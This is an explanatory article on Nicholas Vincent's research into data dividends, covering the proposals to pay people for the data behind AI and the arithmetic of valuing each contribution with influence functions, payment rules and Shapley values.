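# Nicholas Vincent on data dividends and sharing the profits of AI

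## What a data dividend is and who has proposed one

Nicholas Vincent is a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University in Canada who studies how the people whose data made AI possible could share in the money it earns. He began this work with Brent Hecht at Northwestern University, and it ranges from computer simulations in 2019 to a tax proposal in 2026.

A data dividend is a share of the gains from AI that people or groups receive, as money, goods or services, in return for data they have already contributed. Vincent and Hecht (2023) use the term in this broad sense in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, where it covers schemes run by states or companies. The term had no agreed definition when Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) wrote *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*. Their draft examines what would happen if somebody introduced a dividend, without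 arguing for or against one. The effects depend heavily on whether the money is divided according to the measured value of each person's data, paid in equal sums, or spent on public goods such as schools.

Suppose a woman in Fresno, California, posted sixty restaurant reviews during the 2010s and clicked on tens of thousands of search results. Vincent would call her a contributor and each review an observation, or one unit of data. A company collects her reviews along with millions of others, each labeled favorable or unfavorable. This collection is its training data, the examples from which a program picks up a pattern. The program, called the model, is essentially a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the formula usually produces the right label when given the words of a review.

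Developers score a model on examples they kept out of the training data. Accuracy is the share of those examples that the model labels correctly. Loss is a penalty for being wrong or unsure, so a lower loss is better. Suppose one model gives a favorable review a 60% chance of being favorable, and another gives it 90%. Both label the review correctly, so their accuracy is the same. The usual formula for loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer, gives 0.51 for the first model and 0.11 for the second. Loss can therefore reflect improvements too small to change any label, which matters when measuring what sixty reviews added to a collection of millions.

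The Fresno reviewer never agreed on a price with anyone. On a crowdwork site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, she would have accepted a task at a stated rate, say, to label 100 photographs, and been paid when she finished. Vincent and Hecht observe that a developer cannot order 100 units of search logs the way it orders 100 labeled images, because clicks are useful as a record of what people do when nobody is asking them to. A data market would not help her much either, because it sets a price for data the buyer does not yet have. Her reviews went into the model years ago, as did much of the news, art, code and social media talk behind generative AI. The line between a data dividend and these other arrangements is sometimes unclear. If a search company paid for access to a year of her ordinary browsing, Vincent and Hecht would call that a privately run data dividend, though they add that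 people behave differently once payment is involved.

A basic income differs from a data dividend because it goes to people whether or not they have produced any data. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a basic income of $1,000 a month, which he called the "Freedom Dividend", as Mukherjee reported in *Meet Andrew Yang, the Democratic Candidate Who Wants to Give You $1,000* (2019). Despite the similar name, his data dividend was a separate scheme that came later.

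### Wages for data

Plans to pay people for what they put online go back to the late 1990s, when several schemes for tiny payments for web content appeared. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who later joined Microsoft, revived the idea in his book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). In 2018, the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl made it into an economic program in *Radical Markets*. They argued that posting, clicking and reviewing are work, and that the companies that profit from this work should pay wages for it. They blame monopsony, the power of a dominant buyer to hold down the price it pays. In their account, this power lets Facebook and Google give users only free services, and no money, in exchange for their data.

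An obvious objection is that the Fresno reviewer may already have received her dividend through those free services, in the form of good search results. Vincent and Hecht let the designer of a dividend count the services toward what people receive, but they also point out that nothing guarantees the public would consider the exchange a good deal.

Porter (2018), in *Shouldn't you be paid for your data?*, reports Posner and Weyl's estimate that wages for data could come to $20,000 a year for the median household of four. They assume that AI makes up 10% of the economy and that the big data companies pay out two-thirds of their income for data, which is roughly labor's share of income in the whole economy. Under those assumptions, a rough calculation gives a figure of similar size. The American economy produced about $20 trillion in 2018. A tenth of that is $2 trillion, and two-thirds of the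 tenth is $1.3 trillion. Split evenly among some 327 million people, this comes to about $4,100 each, or a little over $16,000 for a family of four. But the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and by Posner and Weyl's own account, labor received only 5 to 15% of income in the largest technology companies. A typical household would also receive such a sum only if the payments were spread fairly evenly, which they need not be if wages are tied to the value of each person's data.

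The economist Robert Shapiro proposed that internet companies split the profits from personal profiles fifty-fifty with their users. The companies would pay the government, which would distribute the money to households according to how many internet users each had. On his projections, a family of four would have received $868 in 2022, InsideHook reported. That is less than a twentieth of Posner and Weyl's figure, mostly because Shapiro's estimate covers only the existing digital advertising business, while theirs covers a tenth of a future economy.

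*Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, a short paper published in May 2018 by Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and three colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, makes the fullest economic argument for wages. It contrasts two ways of treating data. Under "data as capital", companies collect data as a by-product of consumption, the returns go to entrepreneurs, and a basic income supports the workers whom AI displaces. Under "data as labor", the data belongs to users, and payment encourages them to supply more and better data. The case rests partly on fairness, but the researchers also think free data slows productivity, because a system that pays nothing gets plenty of clicks from people amusing themselves and very little from skilled people at work, such as translators, who have little reason to give away good translations.

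Their evidence for monopsony includes early results from a Microsoft program that gave users loyalty points for searching on Bing. The number of searches by active users responded very little to the size of the reward, so a buyer could pay badly and lose hardly any supply. This weakens the argument from incentives, because higher pay would not bring many more searches, and the productivity case has to rest on better data instead. The economists also concede that users do not create data alone, since firms must track, record and organize it. Lanier and Weyl worked at Microsoft, which the paper names as a company that might benefit if users came to think of themselves as producers.

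Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues proposed setting each wage by the marginal value of data points, meaning what each one adds to the model's predictions, and they were already working on ways to measure it. Vincent calls this kind of payment "meritocratic", and his first simulations test how it would affect the distribution of money.

Someone also has to bargain for the wage. The Fresno reviewer has no leverage alone, because Google would not notice if she left. Posner and Weyl therefore imagined a data labor union that recruits members with the promise of higher pay and, once it is large enough, threatens a strike. In the simple version, members stay off Facebook for a day. In another, they reach Facebook only through the union's own platform, so the union can block access during a dispute and no member can secretly break the strike. A strike would deprive Facebook of both data and an audience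 for its advertisements. The union would also certify the quality of its members' data and help them build skills. Posner and Weyl admit that it might abuse its authority, but judge the risk worth taking while no market for data labor exists.

Lanier and Weyl called these bargaining bodies "mediators of individual data" in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (Harvard Business Review, September 2018). The blogger Eponymous Pickle asked who would govern the mediators in *Microsoft Says Elite MIDS Should Govern our Data* (2018). Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a later answer from the political economist Divya Siddarth and colleagues, who would make the mediators cooperatives with a legal duty to their members, much like a financial adviser's. They had circulated the plan among legislators in the United States and the European Union, together with a draft Data Freedom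 Act that Weyl had helped to write. Unlike the 2018 papers, Siddarth starts from the idea that most data has no single owner whom a company could pay. An email thread has a sender, a recipient and several people in copy, and a tagged photograph shows several faces. Vincent's later work discusses groups of this kind as "data coalitions".

### Newsom's sentence

Gavin Newsom brought the phrase "data dividend" into high-level politics on February 12, 2019, in *State of the State* (2019), his first such address as governor of California. He told the legislature that consumers should be able to "share in the wealth that is created from their data", and had asked his staff to develop a proposal. KQED noted that he gave no hint whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to individual customers or something else. Any such scheme is defined by who pays, who receives and why, and Newsom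 settled very little on these points. The companies that make billions from personal data would presumably pay, and Californians would receive the money. He based the idea on ownership, saying "your data has value, and it belongs to you."

Vincent and Hecht point out that the sentence about shared wealth supports two different programs. "Their data" can mean the data of all Californians taken together, in which case the state has to estimate one total. If it collected $4 billion on behalf of about 40 million residents, each would get $100, including both the Fresno reviewer and a neighbor who has never posted a word. The phrase can also mean each person's own data, in which case the state has to work out how much the reviewer's sixty reviews contributed to a model and pay her for that, and her neighbor would get a different amount. Vincent and Hecht say that early discussion leaned toward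 the individual reading. The California Data Dividends Working Group (2020), which formed in response to the speech, chose the collective one and proposed public goods instead of personal payments.

### Yang's project and its critics

Yang launched the Data Dividend Project in June 2020 to get technology companies to pay the people who signed up. In *Make tech companies pay you for your data* (2020), Yang argued that people should own the data their activities generate, and that if anyone makes money from it, it should be them. The project relied on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020. The act lets residents see what data a company holds on them, have it deleted, refuse its sale, and appoint an "authorized agent" to use these rights for them. Yang reasoned that if hundreds of thousands of people appointed the project as their agent, companies would have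 to respect their rights, pay them or risk losing the data.

The law does not mention companies paying for data, as a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Andrew Yang is Pushing Big Tech To Pay Users For Data* (2020) shows, so the plan depended entirely on the threat of mass refusal. That threat is weak for past data. The Fresno reviewer can have her old reviews deleted, but the company has already trained its model on them.

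Edward Ongweso Jr. attacked the project within days, in VICE's *Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Isn't Radical, It's Useless*. Yang had spoken of members getting "$20, $50, or $100". Ongweso calculated that in the most generous case, a company paying $100 a year to each of a million people would owe $100 million. Facebook's annual revenue was about $70 billion, and it had recently absorbed a $5 billion fine for mishandling users' data, so a bill of that size would not change its behavior. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of a data protection group, told Ongweso that one month of a person's location data is enough to work out where that person lives, shops and exercises, so a buyer has no need to pay for the next month.

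The arithmetic is correct and uses Yang's own numbers. His original pitch addressed the problem by treating the first small payments as a way to recruit members. People would tell their friends, membership would grow, and the project could then change practices across the industry. Whether $20 would lead to such growth is a guess. Ongweso preferred a dividend from companies' overall profits, like the yearly payment that Alaska makes to its residents from oil money. That could also be a data dividend under Vincent and Hecht's definition, so the disagreement is much more about who sets the amount and how large it is than about whether the public should get a share.

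Hayley Tsukayama objects to putting any price on personal data. *Why Getting Paid for Your Data Is a Bad Deal* (2020), which she wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that privacy is a right and that people do not put a price on their freedom of speech. The payments would also be small. Facebook's worldwide revenue in 2019, before any costs, was about $7 per user per quarter. Companies know best what the data earns them and have every reason to name a low figure. The price also bears no relation to the possible harm. Data brokers sold lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as depression or anorexia for $79, about eight cents a person. Above all, small payments would tempt people who need the money. Tsukayama expects poor people, often from communities of color, to give up the most data, and the country to divide into privacy "haves" and "have-nots".

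Vincent and Hecht accept much of this and agree that there are reasons to oppose many versions of the dividend, especially those that pay little and don't change who holds power. The pressure on poor people is strongest when they must provide new data to be paid, as they would under Yang's bargain or a wage per click. A dividend for the Fresno reviewer's old reviews would require nothing more of her, and an equal payment to every resident would not increase if she disclosed more. But a program that pays for individual contributions cannot remain limited to past data for long. Vincent and Hecht warn that once the first checks arrive, some people will start producing data in the hope of receiving more.

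## Paying each person by the effect of their data

Before anyone can pay the Fresno reviewer for the effect of her reviews, somebody has to decide where the money comes from, which AI programs count and how far back to look. Vincent and colleagues drew up a list of these decisions in 2019, from academic papers, press coverage and conversations with other researchers. Their list has six design choices:

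- Funding, or where the money comes from. A state could tax the revenue that companies earn from AI, or charge them for each unit of data they use.
- Implementer, or who runs the scheme. California could do it, but a state may not be able to inspect a company's models and records.
- Tasks, or which uses of AI count. A scheme might cover programs that sort restaurant reviews and leave out spam filters.
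- Time period. The money could go only to people who wrote reviews in the past, or also to those who write them from now on.
- Disbursement, or the form the dividend takes. Each contributor could get a check, or the money could go to schools.
- Observation valuation, or how much each unit of data counts. Every review could earn a dollar, or a review could earn more if it improved the model more.

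The researchers then simulated dividends, varying only two of these choices, the tasks and the valuation. They assumed personal payments for past data, made by an implementer with full access to the data and models. They left funding open by calculating each person's share of a pot of unspecified size. Because most of the public discussion assumed meritocratic payment, they concentrated on it.

### Leaving one review out

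The simulations rest on the leave-one-out value, which is the change in a model's performance when one contribution is missing from the full dataset. If *L*(*D*) is the model's loss on test examples after training on the whole dataset *D*, the value of observation *i* is

*v*ᵢ = *L*(*D* without *i*) − *L*(*D*)

Suppose the loss is 0.3000 with one of the Fresno reviews in the training data and 0.3002 without it. The review's value is then 0.0002. If the loss falls when the review is removed, its value is negative, meaning the review made the model worse.

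The exact calculation requires retraining the model once for every training example, and the datasets in the study had between 242 and about 420,000 examples. Vincent and colleagues avoided this retraining by using influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s that Koh and Liang adapted to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

Training ideally ends at the setting of the model's adjustable numbers where the average loss on the training data is lowest. If one review counts for very slightly more in that average, the lowest point moves a little, and calculus gives the size and direction of the move without any retraining. Removing one review out of *n* amounts to lowering its weight by 1/*n*, so the same calculation gives an estimate of the leave-one-out value:

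*v*ᵢ ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*i*)

Here *g*(*i*) is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how the loss on observation *i* would change if that number moved slightly. *g*(test) is the same list for the test examples. *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves around its lowest point. Where it curves sharply, removing one review changes the model little because the other data constrain it tightly. The estimate is positive if training on the review tends to lower the loss on the test examples, and negative if it tends to raise it.

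The mathematics requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and a model trained to the bottom of the bowl. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of an example and turns the sum into a probability, meets these conditions, but neural networks generally do not. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual changes for a neural network, but they tested only the 100 most influential training images and measured their effect on a single test image, which the network had misclassified.

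Paying a dividend requires a value for everyone, including people whose data had little effect, so Vincent and colleagues repeated the check on 100 random training observations for each task. The average correlation was 0.93 for logistic regression, 0.63 for support vector machines (which separate two classes by the widest possible gap), and 0.24 for a neural network. The neural network figure comes from a single dataset of clothing images, and it rose to 0.79 when they looked only at the 50 most influential images.

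A correlation of 0.24 means the estimates accounted for only about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in the actual values. If a company used them to pay contributors to a neural network, the few people with the most influential data might get roughly the right amount, but most of the others would get a nearly random amount.

Influence estimates take much less computation than they did in 2019. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that preparing them for 3.8 million training examples on a language model with 70 billion parameters took about eight days. Their accuracy is harder to establish. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain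 the fact or pattern. In a small preliminary test in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), influence scores ran opposite to the measured usefulness of the data in several domains.

The exact leave-one-out value has problems too. Sindlinger and colleagues note that it is very sensitive to chance in retraining, such as the model's random starting numbers, and can miss the combined effect of groups of examples. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a newer method, MAGIC, that removes this source of variation by fixing the starting numbers and the order of the data. It then computes the influence exactly, but only for that one training run. If the company had shuffled its data differently, the Fresno reviewer might have earned a different amount for the same sixty reviews.

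### From values to payments

Since some values are negative and Vincent and colleagues assumed that no early scheme would send contributors a bill, they needed a payment rule to turn the values into shares of the pot. They tried four:

- Shift: subtract the lowest value from everyone's, then pay in proportion to the results.
- Absolute value: drop the minus signs, then apply the shift rule.
- Clipping: set all negative values to zero, then pay in proportion to what remains.
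- Binning: pay everyone at or above the median value twice as much as everyone below it.

The absolute value rule rewards harmful data, which can help a developer find mistakes. For example, a handwritten 7 with a bar through it may make a model worse at telling 7s from 1s, which shows the developer that the model has not learned to handle barred 7s.

A small example, adapted from Vincent and Hecht, shows how the shift and clipping rules differ. Three people share $300. Eli's data has a value of 0, Alice's 0.1 and Bob's 0.2. Under either rule, Eli gets nothing, Alice gets $100 and Bob gets $200. (Vincent and Hecht start with Alice and Bob alone, but then Alice has the lowest value and their shift formula pays her nothing.)

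Now Chen joins with a value of −0.1. Under shift, everyone's value goes up by 0.1, so Alice has 0.2 and Bob 0.3, and Bob gets 1.5 times as much as Alice instead of twice as much. When Di joins with −0.2, Alice has 0.3 and Bob 0.4, and the ratio falls to 1.33. Under clipping, Chen and Di both count as zero, and Bob still gets twice as much as Alice. With all five people in the scheme, the four rules divide the $300 as follows:

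| | Value | Shift | Absolute value | Clipping | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.2 | $120 | $100 | $200 | $75 |
| Alice | 0.1 | $90 | $50 | $100 | $75 |
| Eli | 0 | $60 | $0 | $0 | $75 |
| Chen | −0.1 | $30 | $50 | $0 | $37.50 |
| Di | −0.2 | $0 | $100 | $0 | $37.50 |

Under the shift method, Bob loses $80 because two other people supplied bad data, and Chen gets $30 for making the model worse. Under the absolute value method, Di gets as much as Bob despite doing the most harm, which would reward spammers.

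Binning limits the damage from bad estimates. If an error puts Alice in the wrong half of the ranking, her payment is at most halved or doubled relative to other people's. Vincent and colleagues suggest that an implementer who trusts the estimates less could pay the top half, say, 1.1 times as much as the bottom half instead of twice as much. But binning also pays Alice and Bob the same amount even though Bob's data helped twice as much.

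### How unequal the payments were

The researchers applied the rules to ten standard datasets, covering income, credit, bank marketing, house prices, heart disease, breast cancer, spam, Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews and images of clothing. The task in each was to sort examples into classes, such as people with and without heart disease. The researchers used the neural network for the clothing images and the other two kinds of model for the remaining nine datasets.

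They measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. It equals half the average gap between the payments of two people picked at random, as a percentage of the average payment. For the five people in the table, it is 40 under shift, 33 under absolute value, 67 under clipping and 15 under binning. The index for incomes in 2016 was 39.1 in the United States and 25.9 in Finland.

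In the eight datasets where each person gave one observation, payments were nearly equal under shift but much less equal under absolute value and clipping. In some of those cases the index came close to 80, about twice the figure for American incomes. For the income dataset, the researchers imagined a fund that would pay about 36,000 people an average of $1 each. Under the less equal rules, a small group would receive $25 to $50 each.

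The equality of payments under shift may come mostly from the rule itself, so it doesn't show that payment by merit is both fair and equal. Suppose one more person, whose data has a value of −10, joins Alice and Bob's scheme. After the shift, Alice has 10.1 and Bob has 10.2, so their payments differ by 1%, although Bob's data is still twice as valuable. In a dataset of thousands, a single very harmful observation is enough to make everyone else's payments nearly equal.

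Vincent and colleagues link the near-equality to a theorem in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019). For models that change very little when any one example is missing, the theorem shows that the difference between any two examples' values shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. The theorem concerns the Shapley value, which averages a contribution's effect over all possible combinations of the others, and not the leave-one-out value, as Vincent and colleagues state. It also cannot explain equal payments by itself, because if everyone's value were a thousand times smaller, the differences would be tiny but each person's share of the pot would be the same.

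So the near-equal payments under shift are weak evidence that people contributed nearly equally. The researchers found the rule almost indistinguishable from paying a fixed amount per observation, which requires no valuation.

### When a few people write most of the reviews

On Yelp and Amazon, one person can write hundreds of reviews, and a small group writes a large part of the total. Payments there were highly unequal even under shift. The Gini index was nearly the same as if every review had earned a fixed sum, so the number of reviews people wrote mattered far more than how good the reviews were. Absolute value and clipping made payments even more unequal.

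The researchers avoided this by adding up the effects of all of each person's reviews before applying the shift rule to the totals. The Gini index was then at most 1.6.

The order matters because some values are negative. Suppose 31 of the Fresno reviewer's sixty reviews have a value of 0.1 and the other 29 have −0.1, while a neighbor wrote one review with a value of 0.1. If the implementer shifts the values before adding them up, and the worst review in the dataset has a value of −1, the shift adds 1 to every review. Her total is then 60.2 and the neighbor's is 1.1, so she gets about 55 times as much. If the implementer adds up each person's reviews first, her total is only 0.2. Suppose the lowest total is −10 and belongs to someone with many harmful reviews. The shift then adds 10 to each person's total, so she has 10.2 and the neighbor has 10.1, and they get almost the same.

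The equality again depends on the rule, since her total is still twice her neighbor's but the lowest total hides the difference. Summing is better justified than a plain shift, because it lets a person's harmful reviews cancel out the helpful ones and does not reward volume alone. Vincent and colleagues also suggest diminishing returns, where each further review earns less than the last. This would directly reduce what heavy contributors earn and would not depend on how bad the worst data is.

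### Men, women and merit

Three of the datasets record people's age and sex, and the income dataset also records race. Vincent and colleagues used this information to compare the median payments of different groups, dividing the smaller median by the larger. A ratio of 1 means the typical member of each group got the same amount. They treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a threshold loosely based on a rule in American employment law for spotting discrimination in hiring.

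Under shift, the average ratio was 1.0, so the groups' medians were practically the same. It fell to 0.7 under binning, 0.56 under absolute value and 0.24 under clipping. For every set of groups in every dataset, at least one rule produced a ratio below 0.8. Under absolute value, the median man in the income data got 2.5 times as much as the median woman, and people under 40 in the German credit data got 1.5 times as much as older people.

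The figures for clipping and binning may exaggerate the gaps. If 51% of men and 49% of women have data that helps the model, the median man gets a payment under clipping and the median woman gets nothing. The ratio is then 0, although the groups hardly differ. Under binning, an equally small difference around the overall median can produce a ratio of 0.5. Payments under absolute value don't jump in this way, so the 2.5-fold gap between men and women is harder to dismiss.

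It is also hard to defend as a reward for merit. The model in that task predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, sex and education. Each observation describes a person, rather than something that person wrote or made. A woman could have earned a higher payment only if the facts about her had been different or she had lied about them. Vincent and colleagues conclude that it is questionable to say that some data has more "merit" in such cases.

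Women may even receive smaller dividends because they earn less. Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, examples the model already predicts well tend to have less influence. Far fewer women than men in the dataset earn above $50,000, so the model can usually predict a woman's income bracket correctly, and her record tends to have little influence.

A person's value also depends on who else is in the data. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Their records included 24 children under 10, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, which left four, and the model began to make mistakes about children. In one of these mistakes, the four children's records were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential ones. The influence was strongly positive for the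 child who had not returned and strongly negative for the three who had. If the hospital had paid for that prediction and clipped negative values to zero, the first child would have received a large payment and the other three nothing, though none of them had done anything to deserve the difference.

"Merit" fits the Fresno reviewer better, because she chose to write and could decide how much care to take. But even a careful review would add little if ten neighbors had already described the same restaurant. Payment by effect might encourage her to review places nobody else has covered, but it can only influence future reviews, and the simulations used past ones. In a post for Data Leverage (2026), Vincent still advises against calculating individual checks for data people have already contributed.

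These results don't show how a dividend would affect inequality in the country as a whole. Vincent and colleagues point out that even very unequal payments could reduce it if the people paid the most are poor. Vincent and Hecht later combined simulated payments with American household incomes. The same payments narrowed the income gap if poorer households had the more valuable data, and could widen it if richer households did. They think richer households are more likely to have the more valuable data, since computing technologies often work less well for marginalized groups.

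## Shapley values and the valuation of groups

Leaving people out one at a time can give them too little credit when their data overlaps. Suppose contributors A and B hold identical restaurant reviews, and C holds different ones. Training on A's reviews, B's reviews, or both adds 20 percentage points to a model's accuracy. C's reviews add 10 points, and all the reviews together add 30. If A leaves, the model still has B's copy and loses no accuracy, so A's leave-one-out value is 0. B's is 0 for the same reason, and C's is 10. A company that divided $300 in proportion to these values would give all of it to C, although the reviews that A and B both hold account for two-thirds of the improvement.

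The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, averages a contribution's effect over every combination of the others. Let *U*(*S*) be the accuracy of a model trained on the data of group *S*. Let *m*ᵢ(*k*) be the average of *U*(*S* with *i*) − *U*(*S*) over all groups *S* of *k* other people. With *n* contributors in total, the Shapley value of contributor *i* is

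*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*) × [*m*ᵢ(0) + *m*ᵢ(1) + … + *m*ᵢ(*n* − 1)]

In the example, this means averaging three numbers for each person:

| | Added to nobody's data | Added to one other person's | Added to both others' | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A's middle figure is 10, the average of the 0 points A adds to B's data and the 20 points A adds to C's. All three people have a Shapley value of 10 and would get $100 each.

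Researchers consider this fair because it is the only measure that meets four conditions, listed in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024). People whose data has the same effect get the same value. Someone whose data never changes anything gets zero. The values add up to the model's whole improvement, which is 30 points here, while the leave-one-out values add up to only 10. A person's value on two tests combined is the sum of their values on each. James Zou, who developed the use of Shapley values for data with Amirata Ghorbani, told Stanford HAI that the method is "very principled" and could become a basis for paying the people who produce data.

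The conditions apply to how a measured total is divided, and the payments can still break them. In the earlier example with five people, the shift rule paid Eli $60 even though Eli's data had no effect. The Shapley value also does not depend on who wrote first. If B had copied A's reviews, B would still get 10, and A would get half of what the reviews would have earned without the copy.

### Small datasets or large ones

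The Shapley value gives each of the three middle columns in the table the same weight. Beta Shapley, a variant that Yongchan Kwon and Zou published in 2022, lets the designer choose the weights. A designer who counted only the effect on an empty dataset would pay A and B each twice as much as C. One who counted only the effect on everyone else's data would get the leave-one-out value, which gives everything to C. The values total 50 points in the first case and 10 in the second, not the 30 the model gained, so the designer gives up one of the four conditions in order to choose the weights.

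Emphasizing small datasets makes a review's effect easier to measure. One more review hardly affects a model already trained on millions, but it has a much larger effect on a model trained on 25. Kwon and Zou found that values that emphasize small datasets are also better at exposing mislabeled data. However, these values measure a review's effect on a model trained on a few dozen reviews, not on the model the company sells.

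In their 2023 study, Vincent and Hecht tested how much this choice matters. They used artificial data from a standard software generator, with two classes and five features per observation. Each observation represented everything one person had contributed. They trained logistic regression models and measured accuracy. In most experiments, they valued 5,000 observations in batches of 200 to save computation. To check this shortcut, they valued the same observations in batches of different sizes. The values from batches of 100 and 200 had a correlation of 0.85 when small datasets counted most, but correlated less strongly when large datasets did.

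When small datasets counted most, the most helpful observation had a value of 7.34 percentage points of accuracy. When large datasets counted most, the highest value was 0.7, and more of the values were negative. Using sixteen classes instead of two lowered the highest value under the small-dataset weighting from 7.34 to 2.90, but spread the values out under the large-dataset weighting. A designer who recorded reviews as one to five stars, instead of favorable or unfavorable, could therefore change what people earn, and the direction of the change would depend on which weighting the designer chose.

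The size of the test set made little difference, and Vincent and Hecht found similar patterns in a real dataset on forest cover. The study is good evidence that the values are sensitive to design. But no batch in the main experiments held more than 200 observations, so we can infer little from its figures about payments from a real company.

### What households would receive

Vincent and Hecht found that payments became more unequal when large datasets counted most, even though the values were less spread out. This is because each payment depends on a value's size relative to the others, so small differences matter more when the values are close to zero. Suppose three people have values of 7, 5 and 3 under the small-dataset weighting. They would split $300 into $140, $100 and $60. Under the large-dataset weighting, their values might be 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The gap between the highest and lowest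 has shrunk from 4 to 0.8, but if the designer sets negative values to zero, the payments are $225, $75 and nothing.

The shift rule removes this effect because it counts only how far each value is above the lowest. In both cases it would pay the three people $200, $100 and nothing. As in the 2019 simulations, the shift rule generally produced the most equal payments, while the clipping rule produced very unequal ones. A rule that paid the same amount to everyone with a positive value fell between the two.

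Vincent and Hecht measured inequality with the Hoover index, the share of the total that would have to change hands for everyone to have the same amount. For the payments of $140, $100 and $60, the first person would have to give $40 to the third, so the index is 40/300, or 0.13. For $225, $75 and $0, it is 125/300, or 0.42.

They then imagined a federal program that paid American households an average of $2,000, similar in size to the Covid-19 stimulus checks. They drew incomes from 2020 Census Bureau figures and matched them with the simulated payments in three ways: at random, with the largest payments going to the richest households, and with the largest going to the poorest.

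For comparison, paying every household $2,000 would lower the Hoover index of household income by 0.007. The dollar gaps between households would stay the same but make up a slightly smaller share of total income. Paying $4,000 to each household below the median and nothing to the rest would cost the same and lower the index by 0.014. Payments by data value often lowered it by that much if the poorest households had the most valuable data, but could raise it if the richest did. The more unequal the payments are, the more their effect on the index depends on whether rich or poor households receive the large ones, which a designer cannot tell from the data values alone.

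### Data coalitions

Calculating exact Shapley values also requires training a model on every combination of contributors, and *n* contributors have 2ⁿ combinations. For California's roughly 40 million residents, that number has about 12 million digits. Researchers therefore test a sample of the combinations, but even sampling takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

Vincent and Hecht propose valuing groups instead. Members of a data coalition pool their data so that a company gets all of it or none. If all Californians joined one of ten coalitions, computing exact Shapley values would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, training runs, while leave-one-out values would take about ten. Coalitions can also correct for overlap. If A and B form a coalition, removing their data lowers the model's performance by 20 points, so leave-one-out values the pair at 20 and C at 10, and the values again add up to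 30.

This depends on who joins whom. If A joins C instead, removing B still doesn't lower the total value, so B gets zero. With exact Shapley values for the two groups, B gets 10 and the coalition of A and C gets 20.

A and C then have to divide their 20. If they test only their own data, A's reviews add 20 points and C's add 10, so they split the money two to one. C ends up with 6.7, although C would have had 10 alone. A gains because the test leaves out B's copy. The Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value to groups, corrects this by averaging over only those orders of arrival in which a group's members arrive one after another. In half of these orders, B's copy arrives before A's reviews, which then add nothing, so A and C get 10 each. Vincent (2026) points to Eric Bax's *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019), which applies this measure to dividends for groups.

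Members could also avoid the calculation by splitting the money equally or voting on what counts as good work. Vincent and Hecht see this as an advantage because the people receiving the money would make choices that a government agency or company would otherwise make. They accept that coalitions may also have to cover some of the computing costs. If 1,000 people formed ten coalitions, each with ten subgroups of ten, and every group tested only its own members' data, exact values at all three levels would take about 114,000 training runs. That is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but still expensive for a restaurant reviewers' association.

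In the simulations, payments stayed fairly equal when there were only a few large coalitions, even under the large-dataset weighting. But the coalitions were all the same size, and each held a random sample of data from the same source. Large random samples from one source resemble one another, so their values should be similar. Real coalitions of photographers, programmers and restaurant reviewers would differ much more.

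### Valuation for large language models

Logistic regression trains in seconds, so 1,024 runs are manageable. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took Wang and colleagues about four days to train on one chip, so 1,024 runs would take about eleven years on that chip. A current model takes far more computation to train. Exact Shapley values are therefore impractical for these models even when data is valued in groups, and researchers need methods that work without retraining.

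In 2023, Vincent and Hecht thought it very unlikely that anyone would estimate one person's effect on a large language model in practice. But they saw an early sign of progress in a study by Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, who had just applied influence functions to such models. Grosse's team found that a small number of training passages accounted for much of the total influence. Even so, in the cases they examined, the model had learned from many passages together rather than just a handful.

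The following year, Wang and colleagues introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which greatly reduced the computation needed for Shapley-style values by collecting them during a single training run. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. At every step, the method compares the slopes for a training example with those for a test example, as influence functions do, and gives the training example credit if they point the same way. Shapley values for separate measurements can be added, so the method sums the credits from every step to get a value for the whole run.

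On GPT-2, this took hardly longer than ordinary training. A more careful version, which makes near-identical examples share their credit as A and B do, took about twice as long. But the company has to choose the test examples before training starts. To calculate values for a finished model, such as one that has already learned from the Fresno reviews, the company would need to have saved intermediate versions of the model, and the values would be rougher.

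The values also depend on which algorithm the company uses for training. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two common ones, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. They estimated Shapley values for the same data and type of model under each, by retraining on random subsets, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only about 0.06. Some of that disagreement may be chance, since values from retraining are unstable. Still, two companies that train the same kind of model on the same reviews with different algorithms could owe the reviewers quite different amounts. Wang and colleagues had designed their method for stochastic gradient descent, but most modern models use Adam. The version corrected for Adam runs at about 95% of normal training speed.

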